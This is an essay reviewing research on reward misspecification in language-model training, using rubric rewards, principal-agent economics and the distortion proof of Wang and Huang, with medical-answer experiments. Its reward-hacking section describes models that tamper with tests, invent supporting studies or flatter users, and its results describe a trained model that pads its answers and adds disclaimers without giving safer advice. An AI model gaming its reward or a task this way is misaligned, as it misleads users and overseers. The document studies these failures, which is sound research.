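# Reward misspecification across task quality dimensions and where to place monitoring

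## Tasks with several kinds of quality, and rewards that measure some of them

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score that a training process maximises and what the people running it want. It occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever scored well. Language models have made one version of the problem common, because almost anything people ask them to write can be good or bad in several respects at once, and the reward tracks some of those respects better than others.

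Suppose someone asks a model whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. A good answer accurately states that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of several common tablets. It is complete enough to act on, so it names a safer painkiller and says when to ask a pharmacist or doctor. It is readable for a worried person with no medical training. It is also honest about uncertainty, because the right advice depends on which tablets the person takes and how well their kidneys work, and the model has neither piece of information. Accuracy, completeness, readability and honesty about uncertainty are quality dimensions, meaning respects in which an output can be better or worse. The principal, the person or organisation whose objectives the model should serve, cares about all four, but not equally.

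In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) write the quality of an output as a list of numbers, q₁ to q_N, one per dimension, and the principal's objective as a weighted sum, W = w₁q₁ + … + w_Nq_N. The principal weight wᵢ is how much one more unit of dimension i is worth to the principal. They use a weighted sum to keep the proofs simple, but this simplification implies that a given improvement in readability is worth as much in a dangerous answer as in a correct one.

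### How a policy learns from a reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs from prompts. Its outputs are partly random, so the same question can produce different answers, and training relies on this variation. In each round, the policy writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring system gives each one a number. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high scorers more likely and answers like the low scorers less likely. The policy learns about answer quality in this process only through the scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, sampled 16 answers per question from a model with 7 billion parameters and used a second language model to score them.

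In mathematics or programming, software can often score a response by checking the final answer or running tests. No such checker exists for advice about ibuprofen, so developers mostly use one of two substitutes.

One source of reward is a reward model, a network that developers train on preference data to score outputs. In the method that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines, annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers commonly fit the network with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two answers score s₁ and s₂, an annotator picks answer 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s₁−s₂)), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being picked. Once fitted, the network can score answers that no human has looked at.

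The other substitute is a rubric reward. A judge (some papers call it a verifier), usually another language model, checks the answer against written criteria, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label them by importance. They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, a mistake to avoid. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. A small rubric for the ibuprofen question might look as follows.

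| Criterion | Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken the tablets | Accuracy | 1.0 |
| Names a safer painkiller | Completeness | 0.7 |
| Says when to ask a pharmacist or doctor | Completeness | 0.7 |
| Uses plain language | Readability | 0.3 |

An answer that meets every criterion except plain language scores 2.4/2.7, or 0.89. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric, combines the criteria itself, and returns one overall rating.

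Either kind of score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the principal's objective. Annotators choose between whole answers, so a reward model has to infer from a finite number of choices which features made the difference. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as r = αq + (1−α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. Maximising r raises whichever of q and s is easier to increase. In a small example from the same paper, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

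A rubric at least makes the standard explicit, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is still a proxy. Training teaches the policy to pass the rubric as one particular judge applies it, so the objective behind the rubric influences the policy only as far as the rubric and judge capture it.

### Four errors a proxy can make

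1. It omits a dimension that the principal cares about.
2. It includes the dimension and gives it the wrong weight.
3. It includes the dimension and measures it badly.
4. It measures the dimensions well enough and combines them wrongly.

The ibuprofen rubric has no line about uncertainty, so an answer that admits to not knowing which tablets the person takes scores the same as one that bluffs. Rubrics typically seem to omit checks for errors and other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. They argue that a rubric writer can list what an answer should contain but cannot easily list every way it could be bloated, misleading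 or subtly false.

A reward can include every dimension of quality and still weight them wrongly. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking of answers, since doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. Wang and Huang give sycophancy as an example: if raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from an incorrect but pleasing one, a reward model trained on their choices will put too much weight on user satisfaction and too little on accuracy. People who write rubrics often choose round numbers as weights. Gunjal and colleagues concede that fixed weighted sums can be brittle and hard to tune.

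Measurement errors in a rubric reward come mostly from the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models, criterion by criterion. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8%. These rates are estimates because the panel, though a better judge, can also be wrong. The mistakes were systematic. Judges gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, read an unstated claim into the text, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the precise claim. Such mistakes are more dangerous than random noise, which mainly slows learning, because a policy can learn to produce the kind of sentence that reliably earns undeserved credit.

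The numbers from the table illustrate wrong combination. An answer that leaves out the warning about blood pressure but meets the other three criteria scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. An answer that meets only the warning and plain-language criteria scores 1.3/2.7, or 0.48, so the summed reward is higher for the answer without the warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the same weakness without any training, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how a summed rubric reward changes. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it.

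This is partly a weighting error, since giving the warning a weight of 2.0 reverses the ranking of the two ibuprofen answers. But no fixed weights can make a tip about painkillers worth little *unless* the warning is there, because a sum adds the same amount for the tip either way. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats weighting and aggregation as separate levels of a rubric reward, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects to flat sums because they treat a rubric as an unordered checklist when some criteria depend on others.

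An older typology divides the ground differently. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards for simulated tasks (traffic control, epidemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and sorted them into three types:

- Misweighting: the proxy and the true reward contain the same desiderata with different relative importance. This is the wrong-weight error under another name.
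- Ontological error: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. Most of these are bad measurement. In the simulation, a large enough policy raised average speed by stopping cars from merging onto the highway at all.
- Scope error: the proxy measures the right thing over too narrow a domain. A city that monitors speed only on highways can push its congestion into local streets, which is bad measurement for the city as a whole and an omission for anyone living on those streets.

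The two schemes do not match one to one. Pan and colleagues classify the omission of political cost from an epidemic reward as an ontological error, and they have no type for wrong combination. Five of their nine proxies lowered the true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. These results weakly suggest that a wrong weight is often less harmful than a missing or substituted measurement. But nine hand-built cases cannot establish a rate, and one misweighting that had seemed harmless, in the Atari game, lowered the true reward when training ran longer.

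### Reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls the two rewards hackable if switching from some policy B to another policy A would increase the proxy reward but decrease the true reward. Formally, J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) while J_true(A) < J_true(B), where J is the reward a policy earns on average.

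Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner would rank them the other way. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking, so the omission is harmless. Incorrect weights can also be either harmless or hackable. A proxy that values the rooms equally is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because the owner then values a clean kitchen more than the other two rooms combined.

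These cases are harmless only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead clean a room with some probability, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can again reverse the true ranking. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 50% of the time earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

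A language model is a randomised policy, so practically any rubric is hackable in this sense, and hackability is therefore a poor warning sign. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability far from guarantees hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition that is easier to test. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before this stage of training, and count it as hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy earned. Wang and Huang instead prove a loss relative to the best the policy could have done for the principal with the same resources, so a model might improve on all four dimensions of the ibuprofen answer and still be distorted in their sense.

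People use "reward hacking" in two senses, which causes a lot of confusion. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploitation of a misspecified reward, in which training reinforces high-scoring behaviour that the developers did not want, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task as the prompt states it. A policy that grows wordy because the reward model favours long answers is exploiting a misspecified reward, even if it has no notion of what the reward is. A model that invents studies when a user asks for three supporting ones is gaming the task.

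Exploiting a reward in training and gaming a task often occur together, as when a coding model learns in training to tamper with the tests. But a preference model can teach flattery when there is no stated task to cheat on, and according to the essay, task gaming can arise even from training with perfect outcome labels. Cheating by a model in use is therefore weak evidence about the reward used to train it. The essay suggests using "reward hacking" only for exploitation in training. This fits the formal definitions, and the weights of a reward directly affect this kind of exploitation.

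### What counts as one dimension

Researchers choose how many dimensions of quality to distinguish in an answer. Gunjal and colleagues list factual accuracy, logical coherence, completeness, style and safety, while Mahmoud and colleagues rate factual correctness, completeness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Wang and Huang compare this choice to an economist's decision about what to treat as a separate good, and argue that their results hold for any choice that leaves at least one dimension unmeasured.

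How quality is divided into dimensions doesn't affect the broad claim that something will suffer, but it does change the numbers. The paper defines an evaluation's incompleteness as the share of dimensions it leaves unmeasured. The ibuprofen rubric leaves out one in four, honesty about uncertainty. If that dimension is split into admitting missing information and avoiding overconfident wording, the share becomes two in five, though neither the rubric nor any answer has changed. The principal's weights should also be adjusted after a split, so that improving both parts together is worth as much as improving the original dimension was.

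When the rubric's author splits a criterion, the reward itself changes. In the table, completeness has 52% of the weight and accuracy has 37%. If the author replaces "names a safer painkiller" with two criteria weighted 0.7 each, one for the name and one for the usual dose, completeness rises to 62% and accuracy falls to 29%, even though nobody decided that accuracy should matter less.

Dimensions can also overlap. Careful reasoning tends to improve both accuracy and coherence, so rewarding a measured dimension may also improve an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but argue that the distortion persists as long as the correlation is imperfect. Overlap is less helpful inside a rubric, where two criteria that nearly always pass together act like one criterion with double the weight. Some methods therefore derive the weights from correlations among the criteria,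 as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes.

The best reason to split a dimension is that treating it as a whole can hide that the reward measures only some of its parts. In the ibuprofen rubric, accuracy has the largest single weight, but it includes both stating the interaction and saying nothing false elsewhere, and the rubric rewards only the statement. An answer could give the warning and add two invented facts about dosage without losing any points. A split is worth making wherever the policy could improve one part while neglecting the other, or where the judge checks only one of them. Where the parts improve and worsen together, splitting mostly adds work.

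## Why effort moves toward what the reward measures

Economists encountered this problem in employment contracts long before anyone trained language models on rubrics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing and to drill the basic skills on the test.

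In the model, an agent spends effort t₁ on one task and t₂ on another, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal gets a noisy measurement of task 1 and pays α₁ for each measured unit, on top of a fixed wage. The principal cannot measure task 2, so cannot pay for it. The agent works on task 1 until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns.

The effect on task 2 then depends on C₁₂, which is how much harder one more unit of effort on task 1 makes a further unit on task 2. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, as when a teacher who has spent the day on test drills finds it harder to fit in essays. If it is negative, they are complements, as when preparing one lesson makes the other easier. One more unit of effort on task 1 changes effort on task 2 by −C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is how fast task 2 gets harder as the agent does more of it.

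Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate from this. If the test measured basic skills without any noise, the rate would be

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the school. In other words, the school should pay for the extra basic skills minus the value of the other teaching they displace. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and each unit of drill displaces 0.6 units of essay writing, the best rate is 0.4. Noise in the test lowers the rate further when the teacher dislikes risk.

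In the extreme case, the agent can shift attention freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, so any bonus on the measured task draws all attention away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a home-remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without those. They prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and, up to that amount, are willing to divide their time as the homeowner prefers.

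Reward training has no real counterpart to the fixed wage, because a constant reward scores every answer the same and the policy learns nothing from it. A developer who trains on a partial measure therefore has to accept some distortion, and benefits from knowing how much.

### The angle between what is paid for and what is valued

George Baker (1992, 2002) and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) treated distortion as a question of direction. The vector γ gives how much a unit of effort on each task adds to measured performance, and the vector δ gives how much it adds to what the principal values. The angle between the two vectors is θ.

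Suppose that effort a costs the agent ½|a|², where |a| is the length of the effort arrow, and that the principal pays β per unit of measured performance. The agent's best response is a = βγ. So β controls how hard the agent works, but the effort always points along γ, whatever β is. The value produced minus the cost of effort is β(γ·δ) − ½β²|γ|², which is largest at

β = (|δ| / |γ|) · cos θ

*Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020), a preliminary conference paper, gives the same formula. Substituting it back shows that the best contract achieves a fraction cos²θ of the surplus that effort in the right direction would have produced. For the two conditions in the paper's laboratory experiment, where θ was 17.1° and 70.8°, this fraction is 91% and 11%. Participants in both conditions moved effort towards the rewarded measure at the expense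 of quality.

The ibuprofen rubric gives accuracy a weight of 1.0, completeness 1.4, readability 0.3 and honesty about uncertainty 0. If the principal values the four equally, the angle between the rubric's weights and the principal's is about 39°, and the best achievable share is 60%. Adding a criterion for honesty about uncertainty with weight 0.7 narrows the angle to 25° and raises the share to 82%.

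These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally. They assume that effort is equally hard on every dimension, and rescaling an axis changes the angle. The angle is also a single number for the whole reward, so it cannot show which dimension is neglected.

Baker's 1992 model produces the same distortion in a slightly different way. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) restates the model for a manager who divides a fixed resource between two dimensions. Before deciding, the manager learns how much each use of the resource would raise real output and how much it would raise the measurement. Strong incentives then lead the manager to put resources where they easily raise the measurement, even where real output barely responds. A policy is in a similar position because it receives the prompt before it answers. If a judge rewards extra length on medical questions but not on arithmetic,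 training can produce padding on the medical questions alone, and an average over all prompts would understate the padding.

### Omitted attributes under complete optimisation

Economic agents in these models stop when more effort isn't worth it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an optimiser that does not stop. In its model, the world has L attributes, all of which a human values, and a resource constraint prevents them from all rising at once. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. Each attribute has a minimum value.

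Their first theorem states that if the proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes, and if optimisation settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

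Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome, though it sounds catastrophic, may not even be suboptimal. Their running example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality. Optimising the proxy completely gives 7.07 on each of those two, zero on the others, and a utility of 14.1. The best possible state, with 5 on each attribute, has a utility of 20. A system that started at 2, 2, 4 and 4 gains utility, up from 12, while one that started at 4, 4, 5 and 5 loses utility, down from 18.

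A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, which here means roughly that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either infeasible or undesirable. Complete optimisation of an incomplete proxy will then end below any chosen level of utility, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse also holds. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition, because each further unit of revenue is worth less relative to the resources it uses, so trading well-being for revenue eventually stops being worthwhile.

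The condition on the floor matters a great deal for written answers. Readability has a fairly high floor, since text can't get worse than unreadable, but invented dosages can do enough harm that their floor is much lower. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about a reward that omits dosage errors than one that omits readability, though it requires optimisation to run to the end, which language model training generally doesn't do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a proxy can help for a while. If it covers the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive, and the optimiser doesn't destroy resources for no gain, then small improvements in the proxy also improve utility.

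### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang combine the economists' setting with a policy that training only partly controls. They begin with four axioms, chosen so that no alignment researcher would want to deny them:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions, q₁ to q_N.
2. The evaluation captures only K of them, with K smaller than N.
3. The policy's division of effort responds to the evaluation. If it didn't, training would be pointless.
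4. Effort is finite: e₁ + … + e_N ≤ B.

Effort here means any limited resource used to improve an answer in one respect, such as computation at the time of answering. Each dimension has its own production function, qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), which converts effort eᵢ into quality qᵢ. Every gᵢ starts at zero and keeps rising, but with diminishing returns, so the tenth unit of effort on readability adds less than the first.

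The first-best allocation is the division of effort that maximises the principal's objective, w₁q₁ + … + w_Nq_N, within the budget. The policy behaves as if it maximised a similar sum with different weights. The effective weight is λrᵢ + (1−λ)wᵢ on a measured dimension and only (1−λ)wᵢ on an unmeasured one. Here rᵢ is the reward weight, the amount by which one more unit of the dimension raises the proxy reward. The evaluation dependence, λ, is the share of the policy's behaviour, between 0 and 1, that comes from the proxy reward rather than the principal's objective. Wang and Huang call λ the alignment gap.

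Suppose we keep only two dimensions of the ibuprofen answer: completeness, which the rubric measures, and honesty about uncertainty, which it doesn't. Both are worth 1 to the principal, and the reward weight on completeness is 1. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and there are 100 units of effort to spend. Effort is then best divided in proportion to the squares of the weights.

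| λ | Effort on completeness | Effort on honesty | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first best) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At λ = 0.5, the total value is only 5% below the first best because completeness has improved, but honesty is 37% below its first-best level. An overall quality score could easily fail to show this drop. The last row is the limiting case that Wang and Huang exclude. It reproduces Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which the omitted dimension falls to its minimum.

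### The proof, and two repairs

Proposition 1 of Wang and Huang has three parts. Unmeasured dimensions get less effort than in the first-best allocation, the two allocations differ, and the principal is worse off than in the first best. The argument is short enough to give in full. Assume for now that the first unit of effort on any dimension is extremely productive, so that every dimension gets some effort in both allocations. (Economists call this the Inada condition.)

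At the best division of effort, moving a unit from one dimension to another gains nothing, so the weighted marginal return is the same everywhere. Call it μ in the first best and μ* for the policy. For every dimension i,

wᵢ · gᵢ′(eᵢ in the first best) = μ and w̃ᵢ · gᵢ′(eᵢ under the policy) = μ*

where gᵢ′ is the extra quality from one more unit of effort and w̃ᵢ is the effective weight. Now compare the two weights by taking the ratio w̃ᵢ/wᵢ, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index. It equals 1−λ on every unmeasured dimension. On a measured dimension it equals 1−λ plus λrᵢ/wᵢ, which is larger because rᵢ is positive.

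Suppose, against the proposition, that the policy gives some unmeasured dimension at least its first-best effort.

1. Returns diminish, so the marginal return on that dimension is no higher than in the first best. With the two equations above, this means μ* ≤ (1−λ)μ.
2. Take any other dimension j. Its marginal return under the policy is μ*/w̃ⱼ, which is at most (1−λ)μ/w̃ⱼ. Since w̃ⱼ is at least (1−λ)wⱼ, this is no more than μ/wⱼ, its marginal return in the first best. On measured dimensions it is strictly less.
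3. A lower marginal return means more effort. So every dimension gets at least its first-best effort, and the measured ones get more.
4. The total then exceeds the budget, which is impossible.

Every unmeasured dimension therefore gets less effort than in the first-best allocation. Diminishing returns make that allocation the only optimal one, so the agent's allocation is worth less to the principal.

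This proof is slightly stronger than the published one. Wang and Huang's supporting lemma proves a strict shortfall only when all dimensions share the same production function. Step 3 shows that this restriction is unnecessary.

The other repair narrows the proposition, which needs the first best to put some effort into at least one measured and at least one unmeasured dimension. This is a mild requirement for most writing tasks. Wang and Huang claim that the result also holds, and is even strengthened, when some dimensions get no effort, but that isn't always true. Suppose quality in each dimension is ln(1 + e), where e is effort, the total effort budget is 5, and the principal gives the measured dimension a weight of 10 and the unmeasured one a weight of 1. With all 5 units on the measured dimension, the marginal value of effort there is still about 1.7, compared with 1 on the unmeasured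 dimension. The first best and the policy therefore both put all their effort into the measured dimension, and nothing is lost.

### How far the premises hold

The four axioms are hard to dispute, but the proof also requires separate production functions, positive reward weights, and a policy whose behaviour fits one particular formula.

In their second axiom, Wang and Huang count the dimensions of the evaluation signal, so a reward model that returns a single score has K = 1. This count alone doesn't establish distortion, because a single score equal to the principal's objective would distort nothing. The proof requires that at least one dimension has no effect on the reward, as with honesty in the rubric. A reward model that reads the whole answer may respond a little to every dimension. The same four steps then apply to whichever dimension has the lowest ratio of reward weight to principal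 weight, and the distortion disappears only if all the ratios are equal.

Raising the reward for completeness takes effort away from honesty only if total effort is limited, for example by a length limit, a cap on reasoning or the reader's patience. A model that can write three hundred words usually has room for the one sentence it takes to tell someone that the advice depends on their kidneys. If each unit of effort is penalized but there is no shared limit, the policy still puts too little effort into honesty, because it acts on (1−λ)w where the principal would act on w, but a higher reward for completeness doesn't reduce that effort further. Training can also enlarge the budget. In the table's λ = 0.5 row, honesty gets a fifth of the effort, so if the useful budget grew from 100 to 250, honesty would get 50 units, the same amount as in the first-best allocation of the original budget.

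In the formal model, production is separate, meaning that each unit of effort improves only one dimension. But checking which tablets interact with ibuprofen helps both completeness and honesty, because an AI that has gone through the cases can better explain that the answer differs between them.

Such overlap can remove the distortion entirely, even without the perfect correlation that Wang and Huang require. Suppose, in the two-dimension case, that each unit of effort on completeness also does half as much for honesty as a unit spent on honesty directly. The first best then puts all 100 units into completeness, which gives a quality of 10 for completeness and 7.1 for honesty. The policy at λ = 0.5 does the same, so there is no distortion, even though the rubric still ignores honesty and the two dimensions are far from identical. With weaker overlap the shortfall returns, so the degree of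 overlap has to be determined for each pair of dimensions.

Links between dimensions can also make things worse. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) treats a model's output as a list of characteristics, some of them undesirable, and limits which combinations the model can produce. In one example, a model cannot avoid hallucinations (invented content) without getting worse in other respects. If such a model writes longer reference lists because the reward counts references, it will also produce more invented ones. The extra references themselves cause the damage, so a larger budget increases it.

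**Positive reward weights.** Rewards often contain penalties, and a penalty can lower the reward for something the principal wants. Suppose a harsh length penalty changes the reward weight on completeness from 1 to −0.5, with everything else at λ = 0.5 as before. The effective weights become 0.25 for completeness and 0.5 for honesty, and the policy puts 80 of its 100 units of effort into honesty. Honesty, the unmeasured dimension, now gets too much effort, which is the reverse of what the proposition predicts.

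Wang and Huang claim only that a policy behaves as if it were maximising this objective, not that it computes it. They suggest testing this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a standard check in consumer economics for contradictions among choices made under different prices and budgets. Passing would show that *some* objective fits the policy's behaviour, but not that the objective splits into λ parts reward and 1−λ parts principal, which the proof requires.

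I think the assumption about the remaining 1−λ is the weakest. Wang and Huang assume it follows the principal's own weights, but a model may have habits from earlier training that favor different ones. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's main result is that when one dimension is badly measured, a firm does best to hire a manager who cares about that dimension *more* than the firm does, because the manager's bias offsets the pull of the bonus. Similarly, if the policy's own inclination gave honesty a weight of 2 where the principal gives it 1, both effective weights at λ = 0.5 would equal 1, and the allocation would be first best. A policy inclined to bluff would fall further below first best than the proposition implies.

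### Below the first best, or worse than before training

The loss in Proposition 1 is relative to an ideal, not to the starting model, so we cannot use the proposition to predict whether training will make an unmeasured dimension worse than it was.

Suppose that before training the model wasted most of its 100 units of effort on padding and put only 15 into completeness and 15 into honesty. Training on the rubric raises these to 80 and 20. The honesty score rises from 3.9 to 4.5, still below the first best of 7.1. If the model had started at 50 and 50, the same training would have reduced the honesty score from 7.1 to 4.5. A score on an unmeasured dimension can therefore stay flat or rise even when effort is seriously distorted, and the proposition does not explain why a score would fall.

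Substitution is the most common explanation in the economic literature. It can come from a resource that was already fully in use, or from the output itself, as when every sentence added for completeness makes an answer less concise. A negative reward weight can reduce effort without competition for resources. If annotators mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so that honesty has a reward weight of −0.5, its effective weight at λ = 0.5 drops to 0.25. Only 6 of the 100 units of effort then go to honesty, and its quality falls to 2.4, which is lower than at the wasteful starting point. With a reward weight of −1 or lower, honesty gets no effort.

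*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested the substitution account on people. Its model follows Holmstrom and Milgrom, with two kinds of effort, quantity and quality, and an employer who can pay only for quantity. Hong, Hossain and colleagues prove that if the two are substitutes in the worker's cost, paying more for quantity reduces effort on quality in absolute terms.

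The experiment involved 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who did simple tasks such as packaging alarm devices and assembling clock parts. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them, so workers had little reason to think anyone would trace a defect back to them. Hong and colleagues hired inspectors who secretly checked all the output and noted who had made it.

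After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target and one round without, in random order. The bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay. In the round without it, workers received a letter encouraging them to work hard, because getting any letter might change behaviour. This letter alone raised output by 9% over the baseline.

Compared with the control round, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Both effects were much larger among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. In the published version of the study, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report that the trade of quality for quantity is significant only for workers on a flat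 wage.

Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the workers were already producing. A piece rate had pushed the second group close to their maximum output, so the bonus could raise it only a little. If that is right, the small response does not mean that paying for quantity is harmless, since much of the harm could have occurred before the experiment began. The same caution applies to a model already trained on a similar reward, because another round may change little if the earlier one caused most of the shift. The comparison between the groups was not randomised, though, because the factories had chosen their own pay systems.

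Other studies of people have mixed results. Hong and colleagues list several observational studies that give the theory some support, and field experiments in which paying for quantity did not change quality. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers raised results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones, contrary to what the critics in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example feared. Complementary tasks could explain the lack of harm, and so could observation. An earlier experiment in one of the same Chinese factories found no trade-off on tasks where managers could see the quality. A study of journal referees found a similar pattern. Paying them to meet a deadline made them faster and did not affect the recommendations that editors could trace to them, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

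## What training experiments show, dimension by dimension

Studies of people don't settle how a language model responds to a partial reward, but researchers can test this directly by training a model on a rubric and then rating its answers on every dimension, including those the rubric leaves out. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small open models that answered medical and scientific questions.

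### One medical model, before and after training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for five passes through 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. They did this twice, once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B, and then did the same with science questions. The medical run with the better judge is the most useful here because judging mistakes account for less of its reward.

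Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they had no rubric. In the comparison without a rubric, they compared each pair of answers in both orders and rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

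| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Whether this model got worse depends on what the principal values. Suppose a point means the same on every scale and the four dimensions that fell matter equally. The gain in completeness then offsets the losses only if a point of completeness is worth at least 4.7 points on any of those four. For a principal who doesn't mind long answers, the threshold drops to 2.0.

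The direction of the changes matches how the rubrics are weighted. About nine tenths of the weight is on whether an answer contains something, and little is on whether it is true or avoids faults. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for criteria that ask for a safety disclaimer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The safety rating still fell slightly, so the model had learned to add disclaimers without giving safer advice.

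Wang and Huang's effort model predicts that lightly rewarded dimensions will get worse, but its fixed effort budget doesn't explain these losses well. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and was still under the length limit, so the trained model didn't have to cut anything to make room for new material. The additions themselves made the answers less concise and less relevant.

Something similar probably happened to accuracy. The judges score accuracy by the number of mistakes, giving a 5 to an answer with one or two incorrect claims and a 1 to an answer with five or more. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that answers that met more presence criteria also made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not change (−0.01). So the model seems to have made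 more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, just as longer reference lists contained more invented references in the earlier example. A patient who acts on a wrong claim can still be harmed, but the result suggests that making fewer claims would reduce mistakes more than putting more effort into checking each one.

Overall quality fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the better judge. On medical questions, it fell by 2.26 points with the cheap judge and 0.95 with the better one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the cheap judge and 0.31 with the better one.

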